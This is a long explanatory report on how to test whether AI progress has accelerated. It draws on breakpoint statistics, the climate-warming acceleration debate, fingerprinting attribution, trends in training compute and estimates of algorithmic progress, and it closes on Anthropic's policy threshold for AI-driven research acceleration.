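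Some of the prediction errors differ by company. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can recognise where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

Uneven progress can also make an index accelerate when no individual skill has sped up. Suppose coding improves by 12 points a year and everything else by 4. An index that gives them equal weight rises by 8 points a year. If new benchmarks raise coding's weight to three quarters, the index rises by 10 points a year, a 25% speed-up that comes entirely from the choice of benchmarks. Separate trends for coding, mathematics and other areas, each based on a fixed set of benchmarks, would show whether any of them had sped up.

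## Testing whether progress has sped up

Progress has sped up if its trend has become steeper. Showing this takes more data than showing that the trend rises, because the analyst has to estimate two slopes, each from only part of the series. The analyst usually also has to use the same data to choose the date of the change. Choosing the date this way makes chance fluctuations look more significant than they are, so the test has to be stricter.

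### A trend with one change of slope

The simplest model of a speed-up joins two straight lines at a breakpoint τ (tau), the date on which the slope changes:

up to τ: y(t) = a + bt + noise

after τ: y(t) = a + bt + d(t − τ) + noise

The slope is b before the breakpoint τ and b + d after it. The lines meet at τ, so the pace changes but the level does not jump. d is zero under the null model.

If the analyst chose the date in advance, the test is simple: estimate d and divide it by its standard error, which gives a statistic called T. Suppose there are n evenly spaced observations with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and a share λ of them come before the breakpoint. The standard error of d is then roughly

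σ × √3 / [n × λ(1 − λ)]^1.5

The product λ(1 − λ) is largest when the break lies in the middle of the series and approaches zero at either end. A recent change is therefore hard to detect even in a long series.

In an invented example, 20 models come out at equal intervals. Scores rise by 2 points per release before the change, and the noise is also 2 points. The smallest speed-up that would be significant at the 5% level depends on how many releases have followed the change:

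| Releases since the change | Standard error of d, points per release | Smallest significant speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 46% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 114% |

An estimated doubling of the pace would be significant after five releases but not after two.

### The cost of searching for the date

These percentages apply only to a date fixed in advance. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the most striking one will find a larger T by chance. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, calculated the size of this effect for yearly global temperatures from 1970 to 2023.

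For a fixed date, the absolute value of T had to exceed 2.007 to be significant at the 5% level. To find the threshold for a search across dates, the researchers simulated 100,000 series with a constant rate of warming and the same noise and autocorrelation as the real record. In each series, they tried every breakpoint except those in the first and last 10% and kept the largest T. This largest T exceeded 3.108 in 5% of the simulations. At a fixed date, a T that large would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000.

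Statisticians often use the F statistic instead, which measures how much the breakpoint improves the fit:

F = (RSS of straight line − RSS of broken line) / (RSS of broken line / (n − 3))

RSS is the sum of squared residuals. With one slope change and independent noise, F equals T squared. The supremum F test takes the largest F across all candidate dates. Squaring the thresholds for the temperature record gives critical values of 4.03 for a fixed date and 9.66 for a search over all of them.

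The most widely used tables of critical values for this test assume long series without a time trend. An analyst looking for a change of slope should therefore simulate the critical value for their own series, as Beaulieu and colleagues did. For a frontier series in AI, the simulation should reproduce the irregular release dates and the rule that only record-setting models count. If the critical value for the invented series of 20 releases were also about 3.1, the smallest significant speed-ups would rise to 48%, 67% and 168%.

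A date can count as fixed in advance if it comes from outside the series. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and an analyst who had predicted beforehand that they would speed up progress could use the lower threshold. An analyst who picked that date after seeing scores climb has still searched the series for a date, even without testing any others.

Searching many benchmarks for a speed-up also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent benchmarks on which nothing has changed, testing each at the usual 5% level gives a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each at the 0.5% level brings the overall chance back to about 5%. But benchmark scores tend to jump together, so this correction is stricter than necessary. A more precise method is to simulate all the benchmarks together with no speed-up, keep the correlations between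 them, and repeat the whole search on each simulated set. The real result must be more extreme than the most extreme result in 95% of the simulated sets. The simulation should also include searches that the analyst made but didn't publish, such as those using other starting years.

### Whether global warming has accelerated

Beaulieu and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of warming after the 1970s. In the record they tested, T was largest for a break in 2012, when the estimated rate rose 53%, from 0.019 to 0.029°C per year. That T was only 1.53, too small to be significant even if the date had been fixed in advance. To pass the higher threshold for a date found by searching, the later rate would have had to be about 0.039°C per year, more than double the earlier one.

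The researchers also showed that the wrong noise model can produce a break. When they assumed independent errors and allowed the trend to jump as well as bend, they found several changes after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. But that model's residuals were strongly autocorrelated, which violates the assumption of independent errors.

Two years later, Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, reached the opposite conclusion. They pointed out that some of the variation in temperature has known causes that scientists measure separately. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, raises global temperature for a while, large volcanic eruptions lower it, and the sun's output varies slightly. Their model was

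temperature = smooth trend + El Niño effect + volcanic effect + solar effect + noise

Each effect lags a measured index by some months. Foster and Rahmstorf estimated the trend and the three effects in turn, repeated this until the estimates stopped changing, and subtracted the effects from the data.

On the original data, they got the same result as Beaulieu and colleagues, even with 2024 included. On the adjusted data, the same test found a break in 2013 or 2014 with more than 99% confidence in all five temperature datasets. They used first-order autocorrelation, as Beaulieu and colleagues had, so the form of the noise model does not explain the disagreement. They also tested for a gradual, quadratic acceleration with a stricter noise model, ARMA(1,1), which allows weak correlations to last longer. They again found no significant acceleration in the original data, but they found one in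 the adjusted data with more than 98% confidence.

The different answers therefore come from the data, specifically from what each team counted as noise. In the British HadCRUT record, the adjustments and the extra year raised the estimated rate after the break from 0.029 to 0.034°C per year, which makes the change in slope about 50% larger. The noise would then have to shrink by only about a quarter for T to rise from 1.5 to 3.1.

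The main objection is that Foster and Rahmstorf's tests treat the adjusted data as exact, leaving out the uncertainty in the adjustments. Lenssen (2026) raises this in *How robust is our accelerometer?* but considers their methods generally sound. Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, makes the same criticism in Live Science's *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'* and still sees no statistical evidence of acceleration. Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that some of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024 may remain in their data. Without those two years, the change was significant at the 5% level in only two of the five datasets. Re-estimating the adjustments within every simulated series would show how much confidence remains once their uncertainty is included.

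The test on the unadjusted data could only have detected a very large change, so its result is not evidence that warming has been steady. Skeptical Science's *The great acceleration debate* points out that a speed-up after 2010 would have had to be about 85% to be detected, well above what its author expected. Lenssen reports that climate models warm by an average of 0.30°C per decade in 2013–2025, compared with 0.18°C in 2000–2012, but individual simulations vary so much that the two ranges overlap. Beaulieu and colleagues estimate that a 39% speed-up starting in 2010 would be detectable by 2040.

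Rejecting a steady trend also doesn't show what has replaced it. Foster and Rahmstorf reject constant warming using either a quadratic curve or a broken line, but the curve gives a current warming rate of 0.25 to 0.29°C per decade, depending on the dataset, while the broken line gives 0.34 to 0.42.

Analysts of AI data could also subtract known sources of variation, such as differences in token limits or in the software that runs a model. But recent models have improved partly by reasoning for longer, so subtracting the effect of extra tokens could remove part of the speed-up that the analyst is trying to detect. Subtracting the effect of El Niño from temperature data poses less of a problem because El Niño does not cause long-term warming.

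### Epoch AI's evidence for a break in 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best score on the ECI had been rising 90% faster since April 2024, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration starting in October 2024. If horizons had been doubling every seven months, 40% faster growth would mean doubling every five months.

The size of the ECI speed-up depends heavily on a few early models. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 for this analysis and warned that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. GPT-3.5 (March 2022) scores 119 (interval 104 to 122), and GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 (interval 115 to 133). Each interval spans more points than two years of progress at the earlier rate would add.

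Progress before the break was also uneven. The record rose by about 7 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 1.5 points in the 13 months before the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. An analyst who started the series at GPT-4 would therefore find a much larger speed-up than 90%. If large advances arrive irregularly, as in a random walk, a slow year followed by a fast one can look like a permanent change of pace. The faster rate has since lasted more than two years, which makes that explanation less likely.

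In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by comparing how well eight curves predicted later data. A line with a breakpoint always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, because it can bend to follow noise. But a bend that only follows noise usually makes predictions worse.

The eight candidates were a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with an optional breakpoint, and five curves that bend upwards gradually. The steepest of the five curves was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each candidate to the data up to a cutoff, measured its errors on the models that came later, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the candidates mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

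Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall on three of the four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these three, reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML V2, but there was little data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI published this result with the other three, so readers can see that it did not report only the measures that accelerated.

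Several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. It checked the ranking by leaving out observations, and included a curve in the leading group if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate check, not a formal statistical test. The 5% is not a false-alarm rate, because removing one model does not show what would have happened with different luck across the whole series.

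Validation on later data doesn't remove every advantage of hindsight either. It penalises a curve that fits noise in the early data, but it doesn't correct for choosing the candidate curves after seeing how events turned out. Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had done well when it divided the models into reasoning and non-reasoning. The test periods also overlap, so one surprisingly strong model can favour the same curve several times.

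A later update by Epoch AI, with data up to August 2026, found that the reasoning frontier had advanced at a steady 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. Non-reasoning models averaged 6 points a year, but their progress was uneven. According to the scores in the update, the non-reasoning record rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months before April 2024 and by 10 points in the following 11 months. Progress in non-reasoning models therefore seems to have sped up as well, which fits a break in April better than one in September. Epoch AI also notes that developers made several changes in the same period, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

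### How soon a speed-up would show

Policymakers may want to know about an acceleration while it is happening. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether the method behind the ECI could detect one that early. The researchers simulated a series of models in which progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast, and generated benchmark scores for them. They then estimated capabilities from the scores and fitted a line with one breakpoint to the frontier. They counted the acceleration as detected if the slope after the break was a large enough multiple of the slope before it.

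With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled pace within two to three months if all models had sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Increasing it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

This speed came with a high rate of false alarms. In simulations where the pace never changed, the method flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. This is probably because the rule compares the two slopes without accounting for their standard errors. Shortly after a supposed break, the later slope is based on very few models, so it can easily be twice the earlier one by chance.

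An alarm from this method is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in pace, and that the method always detects a real doubling. With the method's false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises the probability to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38), or about 40%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would raise the probability to 83%. The researchers call their rule ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

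Detecting a speed-up in real data would probably also take longer than in the simulations. One of the simulated settings has 600 models over ten years, each with independent noise, but the noise in real models is not independent.

When applied to real data, the method put the break in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just under the method's threshold of two, so it did not detect an acceleration. Epoch AI's December result agrees on the date, but both analyses use largely the same benchmark scores, so this is not independent confirmation.

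Checking for a break after every release makes false alarms more likely. Even for a simple average, testing at the 5% level ten times as data accumulate gives a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 prompted such a check. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reported that the model was about on trend in outside estimates of its ECI score but well above it on Anthropic's internal index. Todd argued that a single model barely changes the estimated trend, and that luck or an unusually large training run could explain the result. The next one or two major releases would be more informative, because a lasting speed-up should put them above the old trend too.

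### A single step or continuing acceleration

A break in 2024 could have been a single shift to a faster, steady pace or the start of growth that keeps accelerating. Moss examined this question in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using METR's task results from the January 2026 suite. Moss's statistical model gives each task its own difficulty and lets the ability of new AI models follow one of four curves over time. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the straight line represents steady exponential growth, the quadratic bends upwards, the power law can bend either way, and the saturating curve levels off.

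All four fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ by years. These are the average dates at which three of the curves reach a given 50% time horizon, with 95% intervals:

| Curve | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
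| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either horizon. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats human completion times as exactly known. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely constrained that date.

These results are compatible with Epoch AI's, mainly because the two analyses cover different periods. Epoch AI compared progress before and after reasoning models arrived. METR's January 2026 results contain few models from before 2024, so most of Moss's data come from the faster period. When Moss added METR's older models, the data showed a visible kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly. Moss did not fit a line with a breakpoint, so the tie between the four smooth curves is not evidence against a break.

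The size of the speed-up also depends on the measure. Moss's straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, which is about 60% faster than a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI found accelerations of 40% for time horizons and 90% for the ECI, but none on WeirdML V2. These percentages need not match, because the measures use different tasks and a change of scale can alter an acceleration.

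The two analyses largely agree on whether the pace is still increasing. Epoch AI could not rule out several accelerating curves in April 2026, and neither could Moss. The best evidence for a single speed-up is that the reasoning frontier has followed a straight line on the ECI since September 2024. METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months lies just below Moss's interval, but METR had changed its tasks again, so the difference does not establish a second speed-up.

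Future measurements should eventually show which curve fits better. If models reached a one-month horizon before March 2028, Moss's straight line would be hard to defend. To show this, evaluators would need tasks long enough to measure such a horizon, and enough of them that one or two unusually easy tasks could not determine the result.

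## Separating compute from other causes of progress

The tests that detected faster progress in 2024 do not identify its cause. Training compute is the leading candidate, because larger training runs generally produce better models and developers have kept making their runs larger. But training methods and data have improved over the same years. To attribute a share of the progress to compute, an analyst has to know how fast compute has grown and find cases in which it did not rise along with the other possible causes.

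### How fast training compute is growing

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth in training compute for frontier language models (the five largest by compute) at 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. Comparing two of the largest models of their time gives a similar rate. In Epoch AI's list of notable models, OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020) used about 3.1 × 10²³ operations and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) used about 5 × 10²⁶, a 1,600-fold increase in just over five years, or 4.2× a year.

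Epoch AI often has to estimate training compute. If a model's size and the amount of its training data are known, analysts can use the rule that training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Otherwise, analysts can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. That share is uncertain. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for the main stage of training, and this range alone can change the estimate by a factor of 2.3.

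Epoch AI inferred Claude 3 Opus's compute from its benchmark scores. An analyst testing whether compute explains benchmark scores has to leave such models out, because their compute figures were derived from those scores.

As with time horizons, these errors distort the growth rate only if they change over time. If analysts estimated the oldest runs correctly but underestimated the newest by a factor of two, a measured growth rate of 5× a year over five years would mean a true rate of 5.7× a year.

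The choice of models matters more. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covers the period up to May 2024, gives these rates:

| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models in all fields | from 2010 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) |
| Ten largest in all fields | from 2010 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) |
| Ten largest in all fields | from 2018 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) |
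| Ten largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) |

A model counts as notable if, for example, it set a record on a recognised benchmark or its paper has more than 1,000 citations. Notable language models have the steepest trend because they started small and caught up with the rest of the field around 2020. There is good evidence that the ten largest models had a slowdown in 2018, but not for its size. The 4.2× rate excludes two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers it to 3.3×.

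All these series rank models by fame or size. Training compute grew much more slowly among the most capable models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Their compute therefore grew by at most 1.6× a year, while that of the largest runs grew by 5× a year. The ECI sped up in the same period, so faster growth in the leading models' training compute is unlikely to explain the speed-up.

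### Whether the growth has slowed recently

A recent slowdown would be hard to detect. When Epoch AI fitted a trend to notable models from February 2022 to May 2024 alone, it estimated growth of 4.4× a year, with an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×, so growth could have fallen to 2× a year undetected.

Data on the newest models are even thinner. At 5× a year, the largest run would have grown from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations to 2.5 × 10²⁷ by July 2026. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses about 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is about half the extrapolated figure, but the guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

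Growth in training compute may slow for two reasons. First, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× a year in 2023 but has grown only 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that leading companies can outpace this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but not indefinitely. Second, longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Without that third, growth of 5× a year would fall to about 2.9×. Epoch AI's interval for the date runs from 2025 to 2029, so an analyst would still have to search for the break, but only within those four years.

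### Compute outside the final training run

The figures so far cover only the final run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and, over slightly later periods, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations than of spending.

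Compute for final training runs can fall while compute for research rises. GPT-5 probably used less compute in its final run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall.

Companies also use compute to answer queries, and reasoning models usually score higher when they can use more of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×. Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, but these totals combine research, training and queries, so an attribution study cannot use them as a measure of training compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to estimate the compute that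 five leading developers use, which differs from what they own because some of them rent most of it.

### How climate scientists separate causes

Climate scientists usually compare observed and predicted patterns with optimal fingerprinting, a regression that the physicist Klaus Hasselmann proposed in 1979:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + u

Here y is the observed change, for example the temperature of many regions over several decades. Each x is the pattern that climate models predict for one cause acting alone, such as greenhouse gases or volcanic eruptions. The noise, u, is natural variability. Each β is a scaling factor, the number we multiply the predicted pattern by to match the observations.

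Researchers get the patterns from simulations in which they change one cause at a time. They estimate the noise from pre-industrial simulations, known as control runs. The estimate of the scaling factors is then

β̂ = (XᵀC⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀC⁻¹y

The columns of X are the predicted patterns, and C is a table of how much each place varies naturally and how closely places vary together. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to changes that natural variability often produces.

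If the interval for a scaling factor includes zero, the data are compatible with that cause having had no effect. If it excludes zero, researchers have detected the cause's pattern. If it excludes zero and includes one, the effect is about as large as the models predict. An interval entirely between zero and one means the cause had an effect but the models overestimate it.

*Improved optimal fingerprinting based on estimating equations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a recent version of the method to temperatures from 1951 to 2020, using 181 control segments of 70 years each. The interval for human causes was above zero and included one, while the interval for natural causes included zero. Human causes accounted for 1.01 to 1.25°C of warming since pre-industrial times, compared with an observed 1.21°C. Greenhouse gases alone contributed 1.70 to 2.11°C, and pollution particles offset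 part of that.

An older version of the method gave narrower intervals on the same data, and the interval for natural causes excluded zero. The researchers think the older version underestimates the uncertainty. So even with thousands of simulated years of control data, how researchers handle the noise can determine whether a cause counts as detected.

### What an AI version would need

Fingerprinting only works if the causes leave different patterns. Suppose, for illustration, that scores rise in a year by 14 points among the largest models and by 6 points among small models whose training compute has not changed. Experiments predict that the extra compute should add 10 points to the large models and nothing to the small ones, and that better methods should add 5 points to both. With β₁ for compute and β₂ for methods, this gives

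14 = 10β₁ + 5β₂

6 = 5β₂

so β₂ is 1.2 and β₁ is 0.8. If each gain has a standard error of 1 point, the 95% intervals are 0.5 to 1.1 for compute and 0.8 to 1.6 for methods. The analyst has detected both causes, and both effects are about as large as predicted.

Suppose developers had also used more compute for the small models, so that the predicted gains from compute were 10 and 8 points. With the same scaling factors, scores would rise by 14 and 12.4 points. But the predicted patterns for compute and methods would be nearly the same, so the intervals for the scaling factors would run from −0.6 to 2.2 for compute and from −1.3 to 3.7 for methods. Because both intervals include zero, the analyst could not detect either cause, even though scores had clearly risen.

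Real AI data might contain differences that help separate the causes of progress. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check should raise scores in mathematics and programming more than elsewhere. Training on leaked questions should raise scores on the benchmark they came from, but not on new questions of the same kind. A secret training method should first help one company's models, while a new generation of chips should help several companies at about the same time.

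There are no control runs, but analysts could estimate part of the noise by training the same model several times with different random starting points. They could also measure how much scores differ between models from different companies with the same compute and release date. The predicted patterns would be harder to get. Nobody has a simulation of the AI industry comparable to a climate model, so the patterns would have to come from experiments on smaller models.

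### Why unrelated trends look connected

Analysts often use the simpler method of regressing model capability on the logarithm of training compute. The fit is usually good, but that is weak evidence that compute caused the gains when both quantities rise over time.

The problem arises even without a steady trend. If two people each toss a coin 50 times, adding one to a running total for heads and subtracting one for tails, their totals are unrelated random walks. But each total tends to drift in one direction for long stretches, so the two often appear to move together or in opposite directions. In simulations of this kind, an ordinary regression of one total on the other is significant at the 5% level in about two thirds of pairs. Statisticians call this spurious regression. Longer series make it worse, because the usual standard error is calculated as if every new value were independent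 evidence.

When two series both trend upward, a regression of one on the other is almost guaranteed to give a significant result. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (Risser, Ombadi and Wehner, 2024) points out that a regression would probably link global temperature to any steadily rising quantity, such as the number of pet dogs.

Climate fingerprinting also regresses rising series on each other. In *Could detection and attribution of climate change trends be spurious regression?*, Cummins, Stephenson and Stott (2022) asked whether this had made decades of climate attribution spurious. They saw little risk for detection, because its null model assumes a climate without a trend. Attribution was at greater risk, because the regression could assign warming to the wrong cause if a climate model's record of past pollution were slightly wrong and the error accumulated year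 after year.

A regression of one random walk on another is reliable if the two are cointegrated, meaning that some combination of them, such as y − βx, keeps returning to a fixed level. The two series then cannot drift far apart, even though each can wander anywhere. With n observations, the error in the estimate of β shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Cummins and colleagues proved that the fingerprinting regression is cointegrated if two standard assumptions hold: the effects of different causes add up, and the models have the timing of each cause right. They then tested this on yearly temperatures from 1880 to 2014. They regressed the observations on the output of a climate model, took the residuals, and fitted

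change in residual = δ₀ + δ₁ × previous residual + noise

If δ₁ is clearly negative, the residuals return to their average and the series are cointegrated. The test statistic had to be below −4.40 to be significant at the 1% level. It was between −6.4 and −8.5 for all 13 climate models, so the researchers concluded that attribution of global warming is "very likely not spurious regression". The 13 tests all use the same observed temperatures, so they are not independent.

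The same test would have little power on AI data. If the residuals have an autocorrelation of 0.6, the test statistic is typically about −6 for a series of 135 values, but between −2 and −3 for a series of 20 models. Significance at the 5% level requires about −3.7, so an analyst with 20 models could not distinguish a real relationship from a spurious one.

A close linear fit between capability and log compute doesn't show how much of the progress came from compute. Suppose each unit of log compute adds k to capability, better software adds g a year, and log compute grows by c a year. If all three are steady, capability plotted against log compute stays close to a straight line, but its slope is k + g/c. With k = 0.17, g = 0.30 and compute growing 5× a year (c = 1.61 in natural logarithms), the slope is 0.36, about twice the real effect of compute, because software improved at the same time.

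### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure improvement in software by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach a given level of capability. They call this algorithmic progress, although it also includes better data. At a rate of 3× a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* separates the two by using families of models. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same methods and data, so differences within a generation should come mainly from compute. The slope within a family gives k, the gain in capability per unit of log compute. The researchers then subtracted the effect of compute from the capability of leading models and measured how fast the remainder rose. The last column here adds the yearly gain that each k implies if compute grows 5× a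 year:

| Family used for k | k | Gain per year from software | Algorithmic progress per year (95% interval) | Gain per year from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) | 0.19 |

The central estimate of compute growth is 6× a year. At that rate, compute accounts for between a third and just over half of the progress, depending on which of three model families the analyst trusts. The researchers are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but could not explain it. If compute grew by only 1.6× a year, as it did for most of the best-performing models after GPT-4, it would add less than 0.1 units a year, and other causes would have to account for nearly all of the observed 0.55.

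Other methods give quite different rates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. For each level, it identifies the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and measures how quickly the compute needed fell. A comment on the forum version objects that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both used a great deal of compute for their capability, so the next models to reach the same level look extremely efficient. The estimate may be right about how little compute others need to catch up with such a model, but it overstates how fast the best methods improve.

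*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the price of running models to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3× a year. It found that the price of a given benchmark result fell by 5× to 10× a year, then used only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this result alongside an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed halves every 8 months and a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the first estimate is based on the price of using models, while the other two concern training.

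Over two years, progress at 3× a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 9, and progress at 60× a year by a factor of 3,600. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates for the main stage of training, with error bars ranging from 1.1× to 300× a year. It also gives a guess that includes later stages of training, which is 10× a year with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

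The estimates differ partly because many statistical models assume that all companies have equally good software at any date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the results in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower than one influential estimate. Almost all the estimates also miss much of the improvement in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a trained network into a reasoning model.

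### Comparisons that break the shared trend

Models released at the same time with different amounts of compute provide better evidence than a long trend, because the date cannot explain the difference between them. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days later. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used about six times as much training compute, but it scored lower on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, at 2.09 compared with 2.22 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

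With the average k of 0.168, GPT-4.5's extra compute should have given it a lead of about 0.3 units. Other differences must therefore have favored Claude by more than 0.4 units, or about nine months of progress at the frontier. One was that Claude could reason at length before answering. GPT-5 then scored 2.65, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5. These cases show that training compute alone doesn't determine capability. It may still have an effect, since the companies also used different methods and data.

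Controlled training runs remove those differences. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times, or 2.23× a year. But the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers a million-fold increase in compute. If the advantage kept growing at the observed rate but levelled off at 10²⁰ operations, the Transformer would be only about 800 times as efficient.

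This result also challenges the idea of dividing progress between compute and algorithms. For an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ operations, using 30 times the compute multiplies effective compute by 30, and switching to a Transformer multiplies it by 6.3. If the two effects were independent, making both changes would multiply it by 189. The measured figure is 30 × 26, or 780. The additional factor of about four appears only when both change, so it can't be attributed to either one alone. An AI version of fingerprinting would need to include this interaction, because the standard climate method assumes that effects are additive.

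Public competitions offer another controlled test. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on the same eight chips, so faster times must come from software. Every record is fully documented. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach considers this valuable evidence but notes that it misses improvements that matter only at larger scale, and that some entries exploit the benchmark.

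Even with perfect experiments, analysts would have to define what counts as the effect of compute, because compute also helps companies find better methods. Most of their research and development compute goes to work other than final training runs, including the experiments that produce those methods. In Risser and colleagues' terms, better methods are a mediator, a step on the path from the cause to the effect. Comparing models within a Llama family holds methods constant and so measures only the direct effect of a larger training run. To predict how a chip shortage would affect progress, an analyst needs the total effect, which includes the discoveries that companies would no longer make.

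Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, creates a similar ambiguity. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training run gives a roughly thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But that run required BERT, and training both models took more compute than training BERT alone.

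## Did AI cause Anthropic's faster progress?

Anthropic has published a rule for deciding when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research, and in 2026 it let METR look for evidence inside the company. Its recent progress is therefore unusually well documented, and analysts have tried to measure a speed-up and establish its cause.

### Anthropic's threshold

The rule is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

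- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and also at double the fastest extended rate it has observed without them.
- It is plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to factors such as more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

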